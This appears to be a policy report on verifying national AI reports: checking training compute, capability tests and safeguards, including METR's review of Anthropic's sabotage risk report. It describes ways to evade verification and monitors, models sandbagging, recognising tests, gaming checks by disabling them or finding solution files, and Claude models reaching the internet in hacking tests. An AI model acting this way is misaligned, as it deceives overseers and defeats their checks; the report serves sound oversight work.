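This check could expose a developer that used 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP but reported 10²⁶. To hide the difference, the developer would need a false training transcript that reached the same final weights in fewer steps. It could invent the intermediate checkpoints, but training from one would not produce the next. Fixing the starting weights matters because the developer could otherwise choose "random" weights that were already close to the final ones.

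The amount of computation needed to repeat segments depends on their length. Suppose the transcript has 1,000 segments, 5% of them invented. Reviewers who repeat 60 have about a 95% chance of picking at least one invented segment. But 60 segments are 6% of the run, or 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the EU's threshold for a powerful model. With 10,000 chips, the check would take 54 days. If the developer had saved ten times as many checkpoints, repeating 60 of the shorter segments would take about five days. Assuming three four-byte numbers for each parameter, each checkpoint of the example model would take up about 4.8 terabytes, so 10,000 of them would take up 48 petabytes.

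Choi and colleagues also found a test that needs less compute, which reviewers can apply to every segment. A model temporarily does better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never trained on. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the data from the segment before it, the developer probably did not train on that data. Their checks can add as little as 1.3% to the compute of the original run. The checks caught every type of attack that researchers had published at the time, but Choi and colleagues say their methods are "not provably robust". The checks would probably miss a developer swapping only a few pieces of data.

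The bigger obstacle is secrecy, because the transcript contains almost everything a competitor would want to steal. Baker and colleagues suggest a separate group of computers that both sides can trust. The reviewers would supply and operate the machines, while the developer would control the building around them and check everything that left it, including radio signals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls such shared infrastructure "a tall order".

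Later researchers have tried to reduce what reviewers need to see. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for checking fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The developer commits to intermediate results from different parts of the model, and protected hardware then recalculates a few small regions that the client chooses. In 2026 Amodo was using a rack of Nvidia H200 chips to build a pilot system that combines recalculation with network monitors. Nobody has yet shown that rivals would accept such a system for a frontier training run.

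### Statements signed by chips

Attestation would let reviewers check what a chip ran without repeating the work. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts, secure boot allows only approved system software to run. That software takes fingerprints of the code and data, and the chip uses its key to sign a list of these fingerprints. Reviewers can verify the signature without seeing the code or data. With confidential computing, they could also run an agreed test on the secret model.

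Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of confidential computing, so the extra cost can be small for a developer that already owns suitable chips. However, the statements are reliable only if the signing keys stay secret, because a government that extracted a key could sign statements about work that never happened.

Researchers have often broken this kind of hardware. Baker and colleagues list several cases in which individuals with small budgets got around leading companies' security features. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 flaws that researchers found in 2024 in its own and AMD's protected-computing technologies. Some manufacturers have improved their security. An up-to-date iPhone, for example, is much harder to break into than it was a decade ago. But a government trying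 to deceive reviewers isn't limited to one device and a short time, as an iPhone thief is, and could take apart thousands of its own chips.

Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself after selling the chip. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

States may also suspect that the designer left a secret way in. In *Part III* of a series on tamper-resistant devices for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose that two rival blocs each build a security processor to the same specification. Every output would pass through both, and the device would lock if their results differed. This might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. Such devices could eventually do more than sign a list of what ran. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a design that could count a chip's operations and prove that the chip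 had not performed certain ones.

For now, attestation helps catch a company's mistakes and casual lies. It is much weaker against a state, so a review team should not treat a valid signature from a state-controlled data centre as proof.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof demonstrates mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that it followed a declared training procedure without showing anyone the weights or data, and reviewers would not need to trust the developer's chips.

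Proving a whole training run takes far too long to be practical. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) explains that the proof has to cover every adjustment to the weights as well as every prediction, which makes it much larger than a proof about using a finished model. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that one system took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a small image-recognition network. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

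Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving the finished model's score on a test. The developer commits to the weights, an auditor then chooses the test text, and the developer proves the committed model's score on it. Proving the main parts of the calculation took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second. The test text was only 512 tokens long, and the example model has 400 billion parameters, so the method is still far from usable on frontier models. The proof also wouldn't settle a dispute about compute, since two models can get the same score after very different amounts of training.

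### Accounting for every chip

All these methods check runs that a developer has declared. To find undeclared ones, reviewers can add up the time every chip was available and subtract the time used for declared work. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting". If too little time is left for a forbidden run, the developer has shown that it did not do one on those chips.

In the example, 100,000 chips running for 90 days provide 216 million chip-hours. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 35% utilisation would take about 79 million chip-hours. If reviewers can account for two-thirds of the total, too few remain for a hidden run of that size in this data centre. Such a run would be a much smaller share of a whole country's chip-hours, and so harder to rule out.

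The developer could log hidden training as serving customers, so reviewers need a measurement the developer does not control. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200 chip. Software learned how the current behaved when the chip was idle or running a finished model, then raised an alarm when the current deviated from this. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

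These are excellent results, but they come from one chip and a tiny model with 168 million parameters. The method also has a serious weakness, because reviewers need an honest sample of permitted work to compare with, and Kimpson found that an operator could corrupt it. Mixing 90 seconds of training into a sample with 28 minutes of permitted work made the system miss all the training in one of the disguised runs, without any extra false alarms that might have warned the reviewers.

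A meter on the whole building would be easier to install. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a way to track that rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs in five minutes. The best disguise they found was to vary the amount of work in each step drastically, which hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the method still detected at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small experiments, training an equally good model with this disguise took roughly two to four times as much compute. The method has not yet been tested in a real data centre, where other equipment with a regular cycle could set off false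 alarms.

Total electricity use is much weaker evidence, because the energy needed for one operation varies widely. In their work on covert compute, Kimpson and colleagues measured a 25-fold range on an A100, mostly due to the number format. A cheat could do the declared work with as little energy as possible and use the rest for hidden work. In the worst case, they could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work could use a faster format. Some such cases may not be achievable in practice, but they constructed one that hid work equal to 0.41 times that capacity.

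The limit fell to 0.059 when reviewers could also repeat the declared work under the same operating conditions and other restrictions worked in their favour. If the chips in the example behaved like an A100, a developer could then hide at most 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half of a 10²⁶-operation run. If reviewers had only the meter, the developer could hide up to about 9 × 10²⁶. Electricity records are therefore a good way to catch honest mistakes, but reviewers also need to repeat the training to catch deliberate cheating.

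### Looking for hidden data centres

Chip accounting works only for chips the reviewers know about. The best place to start looking for others is the supply chain, because so few companies are in it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that only three companies make the fast memory they need. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, they report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think many of the other 4.5 million can be traced too, but that about a million may not be traceable. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal which building it is in. Epoch AI had located facilities housing only 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for large facilities.

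Satellites can find big data centres by their cooling equipment. The table shows Koopmanschap and Barten's description of data centres of different sizes and how long each would take to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming the chip speed and utilisation from the example.

| Chips | Power | What is visible from outside | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | A very large site that is difficult to conceal | 33 days |
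| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building this small | 11 months |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 9 years |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 91 years |

The table suggests that a building small enough to escape satellites would need years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but this assumes that the operator makes no effort to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites, even ones with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Their 10 MW limit also rests on a single public study, whose software found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be better at finding such sites.

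Electricity companies' records could help identify data centres, which use power steadily day and night. But cryptocurrency mines do too, and the United States has 137 known mines, some as large as 500 MW. A site that generates its own power might not appear in the records.

Intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites without the host's cooperation, but other governments may have no way to check what the agencies tell them. They would also have reason to be suspicious after UNSCOM. A review team could use an agency's tip to decide what to ask, then base its findings on evidence it could examine itself.

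Potential whistleblowers may not know what their company or government has reported. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of their employer's claims in confidence and holding regular in-person meetings between employees and reviewers. If every employee attended, the company could not tell from the meetings who had reported a problem.

### When compute is a poor measure

Developers increasingly improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its weights according to how well it does. Much of the computing goes into the attempts. Suppose the example model generates 10¹⁴ tokens of attempts and then trains on a tenth of them. Generating them takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the training takes another 2.4 × 10²⁵. A report that counted only the training would leave out more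 than three-quarters of the work and make a run of just over 10²⁶ FLOP appear well below the threshold.

Reinforcement learning also weakens the checks. While the model makes its attempts, its chips do much the same work as chips that serve customers, so a power monitor might not detect anything unusual. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that Choi and colleagues' method does not apply when the developer doesn't know all the data before training begins. An agreement could require developers to count and save the attempts, but reviewers would then need a new way to repeat the run.

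In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, which can give it much of the large model's ability for a fraction of the compute. A small model with 3 × 10¹⁰ parameters, trained on 2 × 10¹³ tokens, would need 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below both the American and the EU thresholds. If the large model belonged to a foreign company, its training run would not appear in the country's report either. Reviewers could ask developers to name any model whose output they trained on, but a developer that had copied a rival's model without permission would be reluctant to answer.

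Spreading work over many sites mainly makes it harder to detect. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each would have as many chips as the data centre in the example, but each would use only about 5 MW, too little for satellites to detect reliably. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. They also suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside. The slow connections could carry text to customers but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange during ordinary training. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), goes further and would require owners to switch off a set of chips if inspectors could not get enough assurance about what it was doing.

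### What was feasible in 2025, and since

Several large studies of AI verification from mid-2025 agree that inspections, interviews and whistleblower programmes could start soon, but that protected chips are not yet secure enough to rely on against a state. They also agree that governments would need a computing centre that both sides trust, so that reviewers could run tests without taking secrets away.

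They disagree more about the rest. Harack and colleagues, the most hopeful, think governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, even under pessimistic assumptions. Baker and colleagues expect cheats to be able to get around both chip-based methods and outside sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart say most of the methods they examined still need years of research, but that physical access can often make up for missing technology. They also doubted that reviewers could identify a chip's work from its power use if a state was trying to fool them, though they thought temporary access to the code might make it possible. The probe tests of 2026 make such identification more likely to succeed, but the corrupted samples show that the doubt was reasonable.

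Many of the same people worked on these studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Miles Brundage co-wrote both the Baker and Harack studies. Aaron Scher contributed to the Harack study and wrote his own. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thanked Baker, Harack, Brundage and Scher for informing its paper.

Tests against real opponents would be better evidence than another survey of experts. According to Amodo, the start-up Lucid Computing is running such a test on servers with H100 chips, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods and publishes the results, including the failures.

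## Checking claims about what a model can do

A test can show that a model has an ability, but a failed test does not show that the model lacks it. A model that fails to write a working attack on a piece of software may be incapable of it, or the testers may have worded the request badly, stopped too early or left out a tool it needed. A national AI report will usually claim that a model is below some danger threshold, which is hard to prove with tests because it means showing that the model lacks an ability.

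Companies may claim that a model has reached a danger threshold or that it has not. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI judged that its new models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. OpenAI also judged that Astra had reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement and that Sol had not. A reviewer could accept the claims that the models reached a threshold with little checking, because they commit OpenAI to stronger safeguards, and would spend most of the review on the claim that Sol did not reach the self-improvement threshold.

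Apparent successes also need checking. In July 2026 NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance for outside testers. It warns that a model can score well by searching for the answers online, disabling a check that its code would fail, or finding a solution file left on the test computer. Testers can usually discover this by reading the transcripts.

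A model that fails every task in a test might still succeed on later attempts. If it fails all 60 tasks, reviewers can be about 95% confident only that its true success rate is below 5%, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all 60 in about one test out of 22. With a 5% chance on each attempt, a criminal who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A claim about a threshold should therefore state how many attempts it allows.

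### Making sure it is the right model

In the o3 and Llama 4 cases, the developers published scores for one version of a model and released another. To prevent this, the developer could file a cryptographic commitment to the weights it reports on, and the reviewers could check the model they test against that commitment. Attestation could confirm the match on a machine the reviewers cannot inspect. If the developer keeps training the model during the review, the reviewers should repeat some of their tests on the final version.

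A model can also perform badly because of how the developer runs it. Storing the weights with fewer digits, which saves memory, can make the model less capable, as can a shorter limit on how much text it can read. NAAIMES recommends trying a few questions first and comparing the results with the developer's published scores. This catches accidental setup problems, but not a developer that published equally low scores. If the model is already on sale, reviewers could also buy an ordinary account and ask the customer version the same questions.

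The reviewers need a version without safeguards too, because they can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have answered. OpenAI switched off its production safeguards when it tested whether GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, could turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on one of these tests and 42.4% on another.

### Agreeing on access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. It combines these into three levels of access.

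| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Ask questions, read the model's reasoning, turn filters off, use a version without safety training | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions), topics in the training data, a list of safeguards | At least 20 working days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also fine-tune the model on the testers' own data and see the probability of each possible next word | Also how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 working days | Large jumps in ability |
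| AL3, "white-box" | Also inspect and change the model's internal calculations | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 working days | Very large jumps, or when the decision to release depends on the results |

The minimum of 20 working days comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Outside testers had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models released in 2025. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods or repeat tests that went wrong.

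Deeper access exposes more secrets. The word probabilities at AL2 let testers measure performance with fewer questions, but they can also reveal details of the model's size and design. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping the model on its own servers and letting testers send commands through a restricted connection. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 today. In January 2026 they wrote that outside testers had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private.

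Setting the level by a model's risk is a problem for a national review, because that risk is what the reviewers are trying to find out. A government could call a model low-risk, get the lightest review, and cite the result as evidence that the model is low-risk. An agreement could avoid this by basing the level on training compute. AL2 would be a sensible minimum for any frontier model that a government claims is below a threshold, since fine-tuning can bring out abilities that reviewers would miss if they only questioned the model.

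### Asking questions the developer has not seen

A model may do well on a published test because the answers were in its training data. According to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers of one reasoning test announce record scores only for unpublished tasks. OpenAI had a similar concern about well-known software flaws, so it built a new test for GPT-6 Astra using flaws from the previous three months.

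Leaked questions can also make a model look less capable than it is, which is a danger when a government wants a low score. A developer that knows which 200 questions the reviewers will ask about pathogens can train the model to get those 200 wrong. The reviewers would see a reassuring result, but the model would still give useful answers to slightly different questions.

Reviewers could write the questions themselves, but sending them to a model on the developer's servers reveals them to the developer. Reviewers would need a new set for each review, or a way to hide the questions.

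### Getting the model's best performance

Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can. Testers reword instructions, give the model more time to reason, and improve the software that stores its notes and passes it information.

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a model's score can depend on the software used with it. The test is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Whether a government would be right to claim that the model scored below 80% therefore depends on the set-up.

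ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two set-ups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so that the model can keep using earlier work. ARC Prize considers the standard set-up better for comparing models fairly. The adapted one shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. This is more relevant to a danger threshold, because a criminal would have no reason to use a worse set-up. But ARC Prize cannot see the preserved reasoning, so reviewers who used the adapted set-up would have less evidence of how the model reached its answers.

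A model's score also depends on the settings used within a set-up. On the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning, 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. Because more effort can lower the score, reviewers should try every setting. The best result is also not always the most expensive. Astra's highest score on the adapted set-up cost about $19,000 to produce, compared with $26,000 for its highest score on the standard set-up.

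OpenAI had found the problem with the standard set-up in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%, although the model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. The test software was deleting the model's reasoning after every move and dropping the oldest part of long games. Fixing both problems raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

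OpenAI looked for the fault because the low score was disappointing. A government will be pleased by a low score on a weapons test and may see no reason to look for a mistake, so the reviewers have to look for one.

People who don't work for a model's developer can also find a better set-up for it. Strands Agents, a free toolkit for building AI agents, raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from a listed 30.16% to 99.95%, according to the toolkit's makers.

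| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up | Source of the adapted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games only | 13.3% | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 99.95% | Strands Agents |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |

Given these gaps, reviewers should be wary of a narrow pass. If the threshold is 20% and the model scores 12%, a change like the one OpenAI made in July would raise the score well above the threshold. The gaps may be smaller on tests that do not depend on remembering a long series of moves, but reviewers would need to try several set-ups to find out.

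### What the network of institutes recommends

Too much tuning can cause the opposite error. Testers who keep rewording their instructions until a model does well on particular questions may end up with instructions that work only for those questions. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. To avoid it, testers should divide the questions into three separate sets:

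- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, to see how the model behaves
- a tuning set, typically 70% to 80% of the questions, to improve the instructions and settings
- an evaluation set, typically the other 20% to 30%, which the testers leave alone until they have finished tuning and then use for the reported score.

A test with 200 questions would leave at most 60 for the final score. Even if the model failed all of them, the reviewers could rule out only success rates above about 5%. They would need about 1,000 questions to lower that limit to 1%, or fewer if they used a smaller share for tuning.

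The guidance also asks testers to record every change they try, why they tried it and what it did. In a national review, this record would show other governments how hard the reviewers had worked to get a better score. Another model often marks the answers, so testers should have people mark a sample and compare the results.

The guidance covers only tests that a computer can mark, and does not explain how to interpret the results. It does not cover trials that measure how much a model helps people, such as the laboratory-planning test in the earlier example of a checkable claim. It mostly leaves tests of AI agents to other guides, although agents are central to hacking. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will give agents particular attention next.

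The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya. China is not a member, so using the guidance in a review system would mean asking China to accept rules it did not help write.

A trial with 800 people would be too expensive to repeat for every model. The French institute recommends starting with lightweight tests to see whether a deeper investigation is worthwhile. Reviewers could do this, but they should also run the full trial on a few randomly chosen models that did badly on the lightweight tests. Otherwise they would not learn how often those tests miss a capability.

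### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if something in its instructions, such as an unrealistic story or a file called "eval", suggests that it is being tested. Testers call this evaluation awareness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived people in tests in 2025, but Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo, an outside evaluator, raised the concern that it may have recognised the tests.

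In 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that evaluation awareness limited what its tests of GPT-6 Astra could show about the model's behaviour elsewhere. GPT-6.2 Astra then showed more signs of it. Mowshowitz concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, it is safe to assume future versions will always know when they are being tested. That conclusion goes further than the reported results, but reviewers should not rely on a model failing to notice a test.

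Some models write in their reasoning that they think they are being tested. Reviewers should report this, but its absence proves little, because a model can recognise a test without writing so. NAAIMES says that measuring unspoken awareness is still a research problem.

Reviewers can give the model the same tasks twice, once labelled as a test and once disguised as ordinary work. If it solves 20% of the labelled tasks and 40% of the disguised ones, the label is probably affecting its performance. Equal scores are less informative, since the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

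### Models that underperform on purpose

Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is a greater threat to a capability test. A developer could train a model to fail questions about pathogens unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. It could also use hidden instructions to tell the model to fail, without any extra training. A model might also underperform without anyone intending it, if it learned in training that high scores on dangerous tasks lead to restrictions.

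In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could underperform in tests undetected when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. This doesn't show that the model does so without being pushed. But a government that wanted a low score could push it in the same way, so the reviewers should see every instruction the model receives, including the system prompt.

An odd pattern of results can also be a warning. Suppose a model solves 80% of difficult problems in industrial chemistry but only 15% of equally difficult problems about chemical weapons. The developer may have trained it to fail, or may have removed material about weapons from its training data, which would be a genuine safety measure. The reviewers could ask the developer for its records of what it removed. A small drop in scores is harder to interpret. OpenAI's newest models did slightly worse than their predecessor on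 some biology tests, which worried Mowshowitz, but ordinary changes in training could explain the drop.

Fine-tuning gives the reviewers a stronger check. They could briefly train the model on a few correct answers and then ask it new questions. A model that already has the ability may start to show it after little training, while one that lacks it should improve more slowly. The reviewers would have to use few examples, or the government could reasonably object that they had taught the model the skill. They could also run the same training on a comparable model known to lack the ability, which would help to show whether the training alone had taught it.

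Researchers can also look for sandbagging in a model's internal calculations. Charnock and colleagues say access to these calculations has proved the most useful kind for finding possible sandbagging in models whose weights anyone can download. Researchers would need AL3 to do the same with a closed model.

### Hiding the model and the questions from each other

A developer wants to keep its weights secret because reviewers who received the model could copy it. The reviewers want to keep their questions secret because the developer could train the model on them, and because some questions about weapons would be dangerous to share at all.

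Under an executive order of June 2026, US national security agencies are creating classified tests of hacking ability. The government then asks developers for access to models that reach a secret threshold, for up to 30 days before the first trusted partners receive them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. China would have even less reason to trust the results.

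Confidential computing offers a way to keep both secrets. A test inside protected hardware would work like this:

1. The developer and the reviewers agree on a program that asks the questions, marks the answers and releases only the score.
2. A protected machine starts the program, and its chip signs a statement identifying it.
3. Each side checks the statement, then sends its encrypted model or questions to the machine, which alone can decrypt them.
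4. The machine runs the test, releases the score and erases the model and the questions.

OpenMined's pilot with the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic used this general approach. Charnock and colleagues are less confident than Lawfare that it is ready for wide use. They say such tools probably first need to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate. Everyone involved also has to be online at the same time.

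Releasing only the score makes elicitation harder, because reviewers who cannot read the answers will not know whether the model failed because it lacked the ability, refused, or put a correct answer in the wrong format. Reviewers could get around this by letting the developer see the exploratory and tuning questions, reading the model's answers to those in full, and putting only the final set into the protected machine. The developer would learn roughly which subjects the reviewers cared about, but not the questions that decided the result.

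The machine's location also matters, because a state might be able to break into hardware in its own territory. The reviewers' questions could be stolen if the machine is in the developer's country, and the developer's model could be stolen if it is elsewhere. Since the model is usually worth far more, the developer would probably insist on keeping the machine in its own country, and the reviewers would have to avoid questions that would be dangerous if they leaked. The reviewers could also run a public model with a known score on the same machine. An unexpected result would show that something was wrong, although a careful cheat could avoid detection by interfering only when the secret model was running.

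### How long a finding lasts

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026 (*GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026). By early September, GPT-6 Astra had raised the company's best score on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3 from 7.8% to 62.7%. On the Paris timetable, a finding that no model in a country could do a given task might be out of date long before anyone published it.

A finding about a model can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. The low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did when people improved the software around them. A finding that a model lacks an ability therefore applies only to the version, tools and number of attempts that the reviewers used, while a finding that it has the ability remains valid for as long as the model exists.

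An agreement could make the negative findings lapse after six months, or earlier if the developer changes the model, lets customers fine-tune it, or learns of a tool that greatly improves the model's performance on similar tasks. Reviewers who kept their questions secret and their testing software in working order could rerun an old test with new tools for much less than the original review cost. ARC Prize spent roughly $19,000 on GPT-6 Astra's best score. At that price, 100 reruns would cost about $1.9 million, less than 5% of the $40 million a year estimated earlier for the reviewers' pay.

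## Checking claims about safeguards

Once testers have shown that a model has a dangerous ability, a government can reassure others only by claiming in its report that safeguards keep the ability from causing harm and keep thieves from taking the model. An American report on GPT-6.2 Astra would have to make this claim, because OpenAI judged that the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

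A claim about a safeguard usually contains three smaller ones. Under the rule described earlier, no one can copy a frontier model's weights without a second employee's approval. A government that reports this is claiming that the control exists, that it operated all year, and that it works against someone trying to get past it. A developer could install the control and then leave it off for a month, or keep it on all year and still lose the weights to a skilled thief.

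| Claim | Main evidence | What the evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The control exists | Policies, design documents, a demonstration | A policy that staff ignore in practice |
| It operated all year | Configuration records and a sample of logs | A lapse between samples, or in a system outside the sample |
| It works | Tests in which people attack it | An attack the testers did not think of |

Reviewers can confirm in an afternoon that a control exists by reading the policy and watching two employees use it. It is harder to confirm that the control operated throughout the year, because reviewers can examine only part of that time. Whether the control works depends partly on what future attackers will try, which records of the past year can't show.

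The doubts also accumulate. Suppose reviewers are 99% sure that a control exists, 90% sure that it ran all year if it exists, and 70% sure that it would stop a capable thief if it was running. They would then be only about 62% sure that it protected the weights all year.

### Lapses that nobody noticed

If the two-person rule was off for three days in a year, reviewers who read the logs for 30 randomly chosen days would have a 23% chance of picking at least one of those days. A configuration record, which lists every change to a system's settings, would show when someone switched the rule off and on again. Reviewers should therefore start with that record and use the sampled logs to test whether it is accurate.

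Much longer lapses can go unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a cybersecurity blogger, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material. The gap concerned chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic raised its rating of that risk. If reviewers had tested the classifier on two random days in a year containing the gap, they would have had a 99% chance of testing on at least one day inside it. To find the gap, they would also have had to test the part of the system it affected.

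Reviewers can also miss relevant logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for hacking tests in which a Claude model had reached the open internet. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found the three break-ins it disclosed in July. The scan, which relied on an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth break-in.

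Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. To measure how often Claude misses a break-in by another Claude model, a reviewer could plant known examples among the transcripts.

The safeguard that failed in all four cases was a sandbox, a test environment that is supposed to be closed off from the internet. A configuration error had left it connected. A program that tried to open a public web page before each test would probably have revealed the error.

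### What 300 failed attacks can show

Suppose outside testers make 300 independent attempts to get past a filter and all of them fail. The true success rate, p, could still be about 1% at 95% confidence, because:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

This is the same calculation as for the 60 failed tasks in the previous section. However, an attack on a safeguard may need to succeed only once, so even a 1% success rate may be too high. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failed attempts.

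The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they often aren't. If the testers tried 10 ideas and reworded each one 30 times, and all the versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the 300 attempts count as only 10, and the limit is about 26%.

Attackers also break the assumption by learning from their failures. An attacker whose chance of success stays at 0.1% per attempt has a 26% chance of getting through within 300 attempts. If the chance per attempt instead doubles after every 50 failures, the overall chance rises to 96%. A test that uses a fixed list of 300 attacks does not measure this improvement.

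Reviewers should therefore let some testers adapt their attacks to the safeguards, and give them at least as much information as a real attacker could get. The result is then easier to state as the effort testers spent than as a success rate, for example "four experienced testers, who had the design documents, failed to get through in six weeks". As with capability tests, the result applies only to the version the testers attacked.

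### METR's first review of Anthropic

The fullest record of confidential expert review in AI comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Much of the argument in those reports concerns misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues that the danger is low, partly because its models have limited abilities and partly because monitoring and other safeguards would catch misaligned behavior. The reviewers judge a case the company wrote about itself, much as a review team would judge a national AI report.

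*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., October 2025) concluded that the risk from the company's released models was very low but "not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which took about two months, appeared the same day. For the review, METR read the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from the company's tests for misalignment, and the internal evidence behind an earlier decision that Claude Opus 4 was below a danger threshold.

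METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny, including that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce its scores on dangerous abilities, and that METR knew of every special tool or setting that would make the model more capable. Anthropic answered in confidence, and METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic advertised for volunteers internally and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is very little evidence.

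METR asked for more detail on five subjects, including how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had reported a concern as a whistleblower. The most productive question was about the model's written reasoning. Monitors read that reasoning for signs of bad intentions, so training that discourages a model from writing such intentions down could make the monitors less useful. Anthropic first said the amount of such training was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

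Fines and whistleblowers rarely catch sincere mistakes like this one. METR could find it because it could ask a follow-up question and Anthropic was willing to look again. But METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective compute had grown from one model to the next, and had to accept them.

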